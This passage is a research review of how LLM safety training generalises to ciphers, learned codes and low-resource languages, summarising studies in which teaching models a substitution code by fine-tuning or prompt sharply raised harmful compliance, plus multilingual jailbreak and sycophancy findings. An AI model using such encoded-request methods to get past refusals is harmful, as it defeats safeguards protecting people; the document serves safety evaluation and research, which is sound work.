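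A lower score on harmful texts may reflect refusals or greater difficulty in decoding, and comparing exact matches with word overlap helps to distinguish the two. On harmful instructions in the Caesar shift, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% to 64%, and its word overlap fell just as far, from 1.00 to 0.65. About a third of its replies must have contained almost nothing of the original text, as one would expect from refusals. In Atbash, its exact matches fell by a similar amount, from 90% to 58%, but its word overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, which suggests small decoding errors instead.

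The Caesar result is evidence against the simplest version of mismatched generalisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet evidently detected harm in some enciphered text and refused to reproduce it, so its safety training had some effect beyond plaintext.

### Codes from outside pretraining

Strong models can now read some encodings that they did not see in pretraining, so Maskey and colleagues' claim that models cannot do this no longer holds for them. These models now have little trouble with the most familiar formats. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each recovered 86 or 87 of 87 messages in Base64, and 53 to 55 of 56 in hexadecimal.

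GardenBench tests less familiar encodings. Each prompt contains a rule, and the model must use it to decode a single word without tools. Some rules have the form *f*(*n*) = (*an* + *b*) mod 26, and others change the shift with each letter's position. The words can include deliberate misspellings, so a model cannot succeed by guessing the nearest real word. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 100%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two DeepSeek V4 models 99%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 11% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2%.

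The Claude scores may understate the models' ability, because GardenBench marks a correct answer wrong if it comes with any extra text, and Anthropic's models often added their reasoning. That probably explains why Claude Fable 5 scored only 15% while Claude Opus 5 scored 85%. The benchmark also has just ten cipher tests, all on single words, so it is weak evidence of how well models understand long passages.

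Strong models can learn a code from either examples or a stated rule. Li and colleagues taught Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet a code by prompt alone, and both models kept most of their utility on science and arithmetic questions in that code. Rivasseau's conversations with frontier models in a code learned from the prompt provide similar evidence.

Bafna and colleagues took several languages, shuffled the consonants and the vowels of each separately, and presented the results to GPT-5.1 as newly discovered languages. When the prompt contained only the shuffled text, with neither the rule nor matching plaintext, the model produced unrelated translations. Word lists, three translated examples and grammar notes helped it read the text. In a sample from five of the languages, character overlap with a reference translation rose from 26 to 42, compared with 61 for the original languages. These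 aids helped much less with writing. On a stricter measure that counts errors, 11.9% of translations into English beat the worst possible score, compared with only 1% of translations into the invented languages.

Bafna and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the text was enciphered and asked it to identify the language, work out the cipher and then translate. It failed at all three tasks on a sample of 150 texts, and it usually guessed English for four of the five languages. GPT-5.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

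Strong models can therefore read many codes that pretraining did not cover, if they are given the rule or enough matching examples. For small models, the 2025 finding is still a reasonable first guess. The only way to know whether a particular model can read a particular code is to test it.

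## Usefulness and safety compared under a learned code

Researchers who teach a model a new code can measure how well it works in the code and how often it refuses. Li and colleagues did this with eight models. In six of them, harmful compliance rose in the code, usually by far more than usefulness fell. The size of the rise is hard to interpret because the models had learned the code partly from harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The controls that leave out those examples give the most informative results.

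### What the study measured

Let *f*(*x*) be a model's reply to a prompt *x*, and let Π be the step that turns any coded text in the reply back into English. Π leaves English text alone, so a refusal in English still counts as a refusal. Li and colleagues measure utility *U* and alignment failure *A*, each with and without the encoding *T*:

*U*(plain) = E[*u*(Π(*f*(*x*)))] and *U*(code) = E[*u*(Π(*f*(*T*(*x*))))]

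*A*(plain) = E[*a*(Π(*f*(*x*)))] and *A*(code) = E[*a*(Π(*f*(*T*(*x*))))]

Here *u* is 1 for a correct answer and *a* is 1 for a harmful one. E is the average over the test items, which are ordinary questions for *U* and harmful requests for *A*, so *A* is the harmful-compliance rate. A point of utility is not equivalent to a point of compliance, so the comparison is between their changes from plain text to code, *U*(code) − *U*(plain) and *A*(code) − *A*(plain).

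The ordinary questions come from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a public collection. Each test has 100 items that Li and colleagues kept out of training. Two other language models rate each decoded reply to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and the reply counts as harmful only if both rate it at least 3. The main results are averages of three runs.

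Four small open models and GPT-4.1 mini learned the code through fine-tuning. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.3 Instant learned it from a long block of coded examples in the prompt. The main code replaces each letter with another fixed letter.

### The main results

The table shows the five fine-tuned models. Each cell gives the percentage in plaintext and then in code, both measured after the model had learned the code.

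| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 57.3 → 72.3 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 36.7 → 28.0 | 78.7 → 65.0 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 68.3 | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.3 → 29.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |

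Gemini 3 Flash, which learned the code from its prompt, complied with 2.3% of harmful requests in plaintext and 43.0% in the code. Its scores on the three ordinary tests differed by 7.3, 0.0 and 2.0 points between the two formats. Claude 4 Sonnet's compliance rose from 0% to 12.0%, and its science and arithmetic scores stayed high. Its MMLU score fell much more, which Li and colleagues attribute to its tendency to withhold a direct answer or ask for clarification when a multiple-choice question is written in the code.

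Mistral and Qwen don't fit the pattern. Mistral already answered four in five harmful requests in plaintext, so its rate had little room to rise. Qwen lost almost all its ability to do arithmetic in the code, although it could still answer science questions, so it could read the code but had trouble reasoning in it.

The plaintext column shows the models after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini scored 79.3% on MMLU and complied with none of the harmful requests. Its MMLU score in code was 26 points below that original score, but only 10 points below its plaintext score after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, its plaintext refusals were also somewhat weaker. Llama 3 8B fell from 50.7% to 35.0% on MMLU even in plaintext. "Utility is retained" therefore means that these models were about as useful in code as they were in English after fine-tuning, which for the small ones was noticeably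 less useful than before.

With only 100 requests per test, the figures are also rough. For a rate of 43%, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 100) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points either way. The three runs do little to reduce this, because they reuse the same requests. Li and colleagues extended three of the comparisons to 300 requests and the gaps barely changed, but the additional requests were rewordings of the first 100, so this is a weaker check than 200 new ones would have been. The automatic ratings look sound: a human who reviewed 300 coded replies from GPT-4.1 mini agreed with 93.3% of them.

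Safety results also vary with the random seed used in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model repeatedly on the same harmless data, changing the seed each time. In the most extreme case, the model's harmful-compliance rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. A five-point difference between two codes or two training mixtures could therefore easily be chance, but gaps of 50 or 60 points are far too large to explain this way.

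### Training on harmless text only

In all the results so far, a tenth of the coded material was harmful. According to the appendix, Li and colleagues produced this harmful portion by taking AdvBench requests that were not in the test, having another model answer them, and filtering out the refusals. The fine-tuned models had therefore practised answering harmful requests in the code, and a tenth of the examples in the prompts for Gemini and Claude were also harmful. Part of the rise in the table comes from what the models learned from these examples.

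The key control leaves them out. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on harmless coded text, and it still complied with 40.3% of harmful requests in code, against 1.7% in plaintext. They then raised the harmful share of the data in steps:

| Harmful share of training data | Compliance in plaintext | Compliance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 61.3% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
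| 15% | 4.3% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 79.7% |

Utility showed no consistent trend. Harmful examples make the problem worse, but more than half of this model's headline rate appears without them. Gemma 7B gave a similar result after harmless training, with 17.3% in plaintext and 49.3% in code. Li and colleagues do not report a harmless-only version of GPT-4.1 mini, so it is unknown how much of its 74.3% depends on the harmful examples.

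In one run, after harmless training, Llama complied with 41% of the coded harmful requests, refused 10%, and gave unclear replies to the other 49%. Excluding the unclear replies, it complied 80% of the time. When 20% of the training data was harmful, it complied with 77% of the requests, refused none, and gave unclear replies to 23%. Of the 36-point increase in compliance, 26 points match the fall in unclear replies and 10 match the fall in refusals. The harmful examples may mainly have taught the model to write a coherent answer to this kind of request, since it had almost stopped refusing after harmless training alone.

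*Invisible Safety Threat* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also describes models that can refuse a request in plaintext and answer it in a hidden encoding. Their training data included some harmful material, so the result does not show what training on harmless data alone would do.

### Making the two tests comparable

A multiple-choice question and an open-ended harmful request differ in much more than harm. To check whether these other differences matter, Li and colleagues rewrote their 100 AdvBench requests to have a harmless purpose but the same topic, structure and approximate length. For example, a request about trafficking endangered species became one about protecting them. Many studies of encodings lack this comparison. Llama followed 91.7% of the harmless requests in plaintext and 87.3% in code. The rates for GPT-4.1 mini were 99.0% and 98.3%, while Gemma's fell by 4.3 points and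 Qwen's by 1.6. Qwen's result also shows that it could read the code, so its failure at arithmetic had another cause.

The required format of the replies differed too. On ordinary questions, the fine-tuned models had to write out the question in English before answering in code. On harmful requests, everything stayed in code. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a harmful request written out in English might trigger the refusal that the model had learned in English. They then repeated the harmless-only experiment with matching formats:

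| Format | Llama 3 8B: plaintext → code | Gemma 7B: plaintext → code |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with different formats | 1.7% → 40.3% | 17.3% → 49.3% |
| No request written out in English | 2.0% → 41.3% | 18.3% → 48.7% |
| Every request written out in English first | 2.3% → 14.3% | 17.7% → 20.7% |

The gap remains when neither test includes the English step, so the mismatch did not create it. But when both tests include that step, the gap shrinks to 12 points for Llama and almost disappears for Gemma. Li and colleagues set this last row aside because it no longer tests whether refusal works in the code itself. It may still be the most useful row for a developer, because it shows that these models can still refuse and mostly do so once the request appears in English.

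The models still differed in how much practice they had at being useful and at refusing in the code. The harmless training data included coded arithmetic, science questions and general instructions, which are the same kinds of task as the utility tests, but no coded refusals. Only refusal had to transfer to the code without practice, so the comparison does not test the two abilities under equal conditions.

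Li and colleagues added the same set of refusal examples to Llama's training, either in plaintext or in code. With plaintext refusals, compliance in code was 38.3%, almost the same as without any. With coded refusals it fell to 8.3%, and utility hardly changed. At least for one code and one small model, refusal is evidently no harder to learn in the code than other behaviour, but training on refusals in English does not carry over to the code. Long, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, found that safety fine-tuning on one linguistic form did not carry over even to minimal variations.

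### What fine-tuning itself erodes

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal even without a learned code. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. Training on general instructions and answers usually weakened refusal. One such dataset, Alpaca, raised harmful compliance in all 21 main runs that used it, by a median of 22 points. Training on school arithmetic or medical exam questions mostly left refusal unchanged. The weakened models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally, since probes trained on the original models could detect the difference in their activations.

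Li and colleagues' harmless mixture contains both kinds of data, including Alpaca. This suggests a different explanation for the 40.3%. On the account in terms of mismatched generalisation, the model learned to read the code and its refusal never reached that far. On the alternative account, thousands of coded examples in which every request gets an answer taught the model to answer whatever arrives in code, much as ordinary instruction data erode refusal in English. The numbers are compatible with this. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Li and colleagues' model, complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests in plaintext after the standard light fine-tuning on general instructions. A rate of 40.3% in code would be unremarkable in that company. (The datasets and harmful requests differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

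Li and colleagues argue against erosion because plaintext compliance stayed at 1.7%. That rules out a general loss of safety but not one confined to the form of text used in training. There is some evidence that such losses occur. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that fine-tuning often damaged safety less when the test prompts had a different format from the training prompts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models looked aligned in typical evaluations but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from their training data, and a code is a very strong cue. But in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), models trained to imitate another model lost safety, and the loss persisted when the prompt format changed.

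A fairly simple experiment would help to separate the two explanations by fine-tuning the same model on the same harmless mixture in plaintext and measuring how often it then refuses plaintext requests. Li and colleagues rejected a plaintext-trained model as a control because it would not be able to read the code. That is a good reason not to test it in code, but its plaintext refusals would still show how much these data erode refusal when training and testing both use plaintext. If compliance rose to around 40%, the code would add little to the explanation.

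A safety test in plaintext would miss the problem under either explanation, so the choice between them matters less to a developer who lets customers fine-tune a model. It matters more for codes that a model already knows from pretraining, because mismatched generalisation predicts a safety gap there without further training, whereas erosion predicts none until someone fine-tunes the model. The fine-tuning results are therefore weaker evidence about familiar codes than they first appear.

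### Codes learned from the prompt

Examples in a prompt cannot erode anything permanently. They can still set a pattern of answering every request, and harmful examples can set a pattern of answering harmful ones. Li and colleagues repeated this part of the study with harmless examples only:

| Percentage in plaintext → in code | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 1 → 11 | 0 → 28 |
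| MMLU | 89 → 83 | 90 → 59 |
| ARC-Challenge | 97 → 99 | 98 → 93 |
| GSM8K | 97 → 96 | 95 → 90 |

For Gemini, the rise shrinks from about 41 points to 10, so most of the headline figure of 43.0% came from the harmful examples in the prompt. Claude's figure was higher after harmless examples (28%) than after the mixture (12.0%). Li and colleagues do not explain this reversal. Perhaps visibly harmful examples made Claude more likely to refuse, or triggered a filter in front of it. The figures include no measure of variation between runs, but a difference between 28 out of 100 and 0 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

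The commercial models also often refused in code. With the mixed examples, Claude answered 79% of harmful requests with a refusal in code, and Gemini answered 42% this way. GPT-5.3 Instant refused 26% in code, switched to ordinary English to refuse another 70%, and complied with 1%. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of mismatched generalisation, in which models stop refusing when the text is unfamiliar. However, Li and colleagues note that they tested whole commercial services and could not separate the models' behaviour from the effects of any filters around them.

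Some of these results are already out of date because the services have changed. When Li and colleagues sent the same kind of prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 in April 2026, they received empty replies with refusal recorded as the reason. They attribute this to changes in Anthropic's filtering and excluded both models. All the models in the main comparison are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The controls should stay relevant for longer, since they concern whether a behaviour learned in one form of text carries over to another.

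### Other codes, other requests and added noise

The result also appeared with other codes. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on two more types of code, again with 10% harmful data. One replaces text in larger fixed-size units, and the other uses replacements of varying length. Harmful compliance rose from 4.7% to 73.3% with the first and from 11.0% to 66.7% with the second. Scores on ordinary tests mostly changed much less, although they varied widely between runs. With a different kind of encoding that reverses text, Gemini 3 Flash's harmful compliance rose from 1.0% to 23.3%, and it lost at most 7 points on any ordinary test.

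Larger open models behaved like the small ones. Llama 3 70B, roughly nine times the size of the 8B model, complied with 2% of harmful AdvBench requests in plaintext and 63% in code. Gemma 4 31B went from 11% to 67%. Both models' scores on ordinary tasks in code stayed within four points of plaintext. The gap also appeared on HarmBench, which covers a wider range of harms. Llama 3 8B complied with 4.7% of HarmBench requests in plaintext and 46.0% in code after harmless training only.

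The effect was much weaker in three-turn conversations. After harmless training, Llama complied in 12.7% of cases in plaintext and 15.3% in code, a difference too small to mean much. With 20% harmful data, the rates were 16.7% and 27.7%. Single-request tests may therefore overstate the gap in longer conversations, at least for this model.

Li and colleagues also damaged the code by deleting, replacing or inserting characters at increasing rates. Each cell below gives Llama's score on school science, then its harmful compliance, both in code.

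| Noise level | Deletion | Replacement | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.7 / 64.3 | 57.7 / 64.0 | 59.7 / 65.7 |
| 10% | 34.0 / 54.3 | 29.0 / 53.3 | 32.7 / 66.7 |
| 20% | 5.0 / 18.0 | 5.3 / 29.7 | 3.0 / 60.7 |
| 40% | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 36.0 |

Under deletion and replacement, the science score and harmful compliance both fall towards zero, as they should if the model has to understand a request to answer it. Under insertion, the science score collapses while harmful compliance stays high. The scoring explains this apparent paradox. Random guessing on a four-option test would earn about 25%, but here an answer counts as wrong unless the model has first recovered the question, so a score near zero means only that the model did not recover the wording. Insertion keeps all the original characters in order, so a model may still get the gist.

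A human check supports this interpretation. At 30% insertion, 44% of the replies to harmful requests were at least partly relevant, close to the 45% that the automatic judges had counted as harmful. About the same share of replies to the matched harmless requests, 40%, were at least partly relevant, even though the model scored about 1% or less on all three ordinary tests. A researcher using only those tests would have concluded that the model could not read the text at all.

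### Sycophancy and stereotypes

Besides refusing harmful requests, developers try to train models to resist sycophancy and avoid stereotypes. Li and colleagues tested these two behaviours on Gemini 3 Flash, with the code in the prompt, and on the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated opinion when a different answer is better supported. In the stereotype test, a question might mention a janitor and a professor and ask who did better at school. The text gives no evidence, so the right answer is that one cannot tell, and the researchers counted how often the model picked the stereotyped answer instead.

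| Model | Sycophantic answers | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% → 68.7% | 2.0% → 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0% → 70.3% | 7.3% → 28.7% |

All four rates rose in code, which suggests that the problem extends beyond refusal. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on harmful requests. Both models had learned the code with 10% harmful examples, and there is no comparison with models trained only on harmless ones, so the harmful examples could have affected other behaviour too. The stereotype result could also include simple errors. A model that processes coded text less accurately might overlook the lack of evidence and pick one of the two people roughly at random. Answers *against* the stereotype would then rise as well, but Li and colleagues report only the stereotyped ones.

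### Internal translation or a shallow mapping

If a model turned the code into the same internal representation as English, we would expect it to refuse harmful requests written in the code. It may instead learn a shallower mapping from coded questions to coded answers, which bypasses the part of the network that detects harm. Li and colleagues looked for evidence in several ways.

After decoding, only 14% to 20% of the words in the commercial models' replies also appeared in the prompt, so the models were using the code to write something new, not simply copying. The overlap does not show how they did this.

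In a more direct experiment, researchers switched off parts of the fine-tuning in the Llama model, which processes text in 32 successive layers. The fine-tuning method leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small set of trained weights to each layer, so the researchers could switch off the additions in some layers and keep the rest. With all the additions on, the model correctly wrote out 85.3% of coded questions in English and answered 57.0% correctly. Without those in the first eight layers, it decoded 2.3% and answered none, while its plaintext score was unaffected. Without those in the last eight, it still decoded 74.3% but answered only 36.0%. With only those in the first eight on, it decoded 48.7% and answered 17.3%. The early layers seem essential for reading the code, and later ones seem to be needed to make use of it. This resembles translation followed by ordinary problem-solving,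 but other models may not work the same way, because this one was explicitly trained to write each question out in English.

The model only partly represented the harmfulness of coded requests internally. Li and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in plaintext, and applied them to coded requests without retraining. They scored the probes by how often they ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. In layers 16 to 20, the score was about 99% for plaintext and 80% for code. In the first eight layers, it was about 50% for code. The researchers then copied selected activations from the plaintext version of each harmful request into the model while it processed the coded version. Compliance fell from 52% to 2% in the model trained on harmless data, and from 68% to 8% in the one trained with 10% harmful data.

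Li and colleagues conclude that the code engages the model's plaintext safety mechanism too weakly. The copying experiment supports this, but the copied activations may carry much more than a signal of harm, including the content of the request in English. Copying activations from a matched *harmless* request would have been a useful control. If that also produced refusals, the intervention would be disrupting the model's answers in general.

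Learning from a prompt may be shallower, at least in small models. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaced some words in short texts with unrelated ones. In one version each word always had the same replacement, so a model could in principle work out the mapping from the examples. In the other the replacements were random, so there was no mapping to learn. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified product reviews correctly 72.3% of the time in the consistent version and 64.7% in the random one. Across other models and tasks the advantage was usually a few points and sometimes nothing, and the internal signs of decoding were weak. These models got most of their score from the unchanged words and only a little from the code. Gemini 3 Flash, which kept almost all of its arithmetic ability in a code it had just learned, must have been doing considerably more with the code,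 but nobody outside Google can inspect its activations to find out what.

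## Evidence from natural languages

The effects of changing the form of text on safety training are best measured for human languages. Researchers have tested many models in dozens of languages, whereas most learned codes appear in one or two studies. Early results consistently showed weaker safety outside English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models, and all were much less safe in other languages. Later results are less uniform, and some models are safer in translation than in English.

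### Toxicity training that carries over

The clearest case of transfer concerns toxic text rather than refusal. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used direct preference optimisation to train six models on 24,576 pairs of English text continuations, with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation in each pair. They then gave the models toxic openings in 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per opening, and the researchers counted how often at least one was toxic.

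For mGPT, a small multilingual model, this rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average across the languages. It fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23. The larger models probably improved less because the number of weights adjusted in training was less than 2% of their total. All six models wrote somewhat less fluently after training.

The proposed explanation lies in the feed-forward part of each layer, which adds up the contributions of many small units:

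output = Σ *aⱼvⱼ*, where *aⱼ* = *g*(*kⱼ* · *x*)

Here *x* is the vector the layer receives. The key vector *kⱼ* detects a pattern in *x*, the function *g* turns the match into an activation *aⱼ*, and the value vector *vⱼ* makes the model more likely to produce certain words. Li, Yong and Bach found value vectors that promote toxic words in several languages, and key vectors that respond to toxic prompts in several languages. English training lowered the activations of these shared units, which reduced toxicity in the other languages too. *SEDATE* (2026) later supported this finding by showing that intervening on neurons shared across languages reduced unsafe output in all seven languages tested.

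If this explanation is right, transfer should depend on how closely a model aligns the two languages. Bilingual sentence retrieval measures that alignment by checking whether a sentence's internal representation is closest to that of its translation. Retrieval accuracy correlated strongly with how well the English training carried over. mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, possibly because it was pretrained on less text in those languages and so aligned them less closely with English.

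Refusal may be harder to transfer between languages than toxicity reduction. Toxicity depends largely on which words a model produces, so suppressing the units that promote those words reduces it considerably. To refuse, a model has to judge what the user wants and then write a different kind of reply. The 2024 result shows that languages share some safety-relevant mechanisms, but it does not show that refusal depends on them in the same way.

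### Refusal training in one language and in twelve

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested refusal directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Their dataset, RefusEU, contains harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. They took versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had already disabled refusals, retrained them with direct preference optimisation on four mixtures of languages, and tested them on 1,400 new requests per language.

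The table shows harmful-compliance rates. "High" is the average for English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and "low" is the average for Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which the researchers class as low-resource.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high | 8B, low | 70B, high | 70B, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal disabled) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
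| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| The six "high" languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English training alone reduced the 70B model's rate in the low-resource group from 68.7% to 9.1%. The remaining rate varied by language, with 19.8% in Slovenian, 13.5% in Slovak and 2.1% in Polish. Training on all twelve languages nearly eliminated it.

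The conclusion that English-only training is insufficient rests mainly on results from this larger model. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mixture gave the lowest rates at both sizes, but in their own averages for the 8B model, English-only training did better in the low-resource group than training on all twelve languages.

A model can be safe when prompted in a language without having learned to refuse in it. After English-only training, the share of the small model's replies in the language of the request dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It probably switched to English, and its success may have come from reusing the English refusals it had just practised. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language, so it had to refuse in languages where it had no such practice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with at most 2% of requests in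 any of the languages, and it nearly always refused with the same English sentence.

Two features of the design make the size of the transfer uncertain. The English-only mixture had a twelfth as many examples as the full one, so some of the 70B model's remaining gap could come from too little data. A run with 34,668 English examples would show whether it does. The models had also learned to refuse before, so English training may have revived multilingual behaviour that disabling refusal had only suppressed. A model that had never learned to refuse might show less transfer.

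Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. After Spanish training, it complied with 0.8% of harmful requests in Spanish, 1.9% in Portuguese and 23.8% in Latvian, so the training carried over better to a related language. After Latvian training, it complied with 35% of harmful requests in English and 8.1% in Latvian. After English training, the Latvian rate was slightly lower, at 6.2%. Refusal training seems to work less well in a language that the model knows poorly.

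Supervised fine-tuning also leaves a safety gap. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao compared English-only with bilingual safety training on small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and found a significant gap in Italian, even though the language has plenty of training text.

### Seventy-nine languages and the problem of conditioning

The widest recent survey covers ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, reports a conditional rate, which leaves out requests that a model already answered unsafely in English:

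*B* = P(unsafe in translation | safe in English)

Mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Safety in English did not guarantee safety in other languages. The risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for every model, but broken translations were also associated with how the families ranked by risk. Migone could not fully separate the effect of language family from that of broken translations, although the differences between models in the ranking remained after every control.

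Conditioning on safe English answers sensibly removes failures that have nothing to do with translation. But it can also create an apparent gap, because models answer partly at random. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering any request unsafely, whatever the language. Of the requests that it happened to handle safely in English, it will still answer 20% unsafely in translation. More generally, if request *i* has the same unsafe probability *pᵢ* in both languages and the two answers are independent,

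*B* = E[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] / E[1 − *pᵢ*]

This is zero only if the model behaves the same way every time it gets the same request. A second run in English would give the right baseline, since it would produce the same *B* without any translation.

Conditioning can also hide a gap in the other direction. If a model answers 30 of 100 requests unsafely in English and a different 10 unsafely in translation, it is much safer in translation. Yet *B* is 10/70, or 14%, because it excludes the 30 requests on which translation helped.

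Rankings are fragile for a related reason. Each model has its own set of safe English answers, so the models face different tests. When Migone compared three ways of conditioning that estimate the same quantity, nine of the ten models changed rank even though the responses were the same. The overall finding that transfer is incomplete is much more reliable than any claim about which model transfers best.

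### Different tests, different gaps

Results for a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, vary considerably with the test. On RefusEU, the standard version complied with 0.6% of harmful requests in English and 34.6% in Latvian. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 97.5% in English to 69.5% in Turkish. The tests used different languages and requests, and they also measured different outcomes, since a reply that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing harmful.

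*A Translational Note* compares its 9.3% safety failure rate with the 79% that an earlier team measured on GPT-4 in late 2023. Safety outside English has very probably improved since then, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The earlier team counted a safety failure if a request succeeded in any of several languages, whereas 9.3% is an average over single attempts.

The strongest models may have no measurable safety gap between languages on some tests. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 for safety in English and across a four-language set. The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on average across the set than in English. English makes up a quarter of the set, so this difference understates the drop in the other three languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall, so it must have averaged about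 (4 × 0.53 − 0.65)/3 = 0.49 in the other three. Four languages are also a small sample, and a perfect score on them doesn't show that a model is safe in languages such as Tajik. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) measured 92% compliance in Tajik and 4.9% in English for a Qwen model.

### Models that are less safe in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) fitted one statistical model to 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Each configuration answered 315 requests from the MultiJail dataset ten times in each of ten languages. The analysis did not condition on English answers.

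The method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the "students" are model configurations, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. For configuration *j*, request *i* and language *L*,

P(safe) = σ(*α*(*i*) × [*θ*(*j*) + *δ*(*j*, *L*) − *β*(*i*) − *γ*(*L*) − *τ*(*i*, *L*)])

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

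- *θ*(*j*), the configuration's general robustness
- *δ*(*j*, *L*), how much safer or less safe that configuration is in language *L* than in English
- *β*(*i*), the hardness of the request in English
- *γ*(*L*), the difficulty that the language adds for every configuration and request
- *τ*(*i*, *L*), the prompt-specific gap, or extra difficulty of this request in this language
- *α*(*i*), how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

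English is the reference, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero in English. If *α* = 1, *θ* = 3 and *β* = 1, the chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. In another language with *γ* = 0.5, the chance falls to 82%. If the request also has a gap of *τ* = 1 in that language, it falls to 62%. A plain failure rate would not separate these causes.

The data alone cannot fully separate *γ* from *τ*, because adding the same amount to every prompt-specific gap has the same effect as making the whole language harder. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests with the most similar results across languages and kept *τ* close to zero for them. They also assumed that most other gaps are small. These choices are reasonable, but the split between *γ* and *τ* depends on them.

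Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones, and two of the five Claude ones. The Grok configurations' average rate of unsafe responses was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

The reversal was less widespread than the number 22 suggests, because the 61 configurations come from only about 16 underlying models. Configurations of the same model differ only in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The DeepSeek configurations also gave unsafe responses only about 3% of the time, which leaves little room for a large difference between languages.

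Zhang, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, a dataset from *All Languages Matter*, and again found 22 reversed configurations, this time out of 53. However, eight Grok configurations were no longer among them, and eight GPT configurations were new. The replication supports the claim that reversals happen but counts against treating them as a stable trait of a model family.

Other evidence is mixed too. *How I Aligned Your Model* independently found that Llama 3.3 was most vulnerable in English. But *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), whose researchers labelled every response by hand, found that English was the safest language for every model tested.

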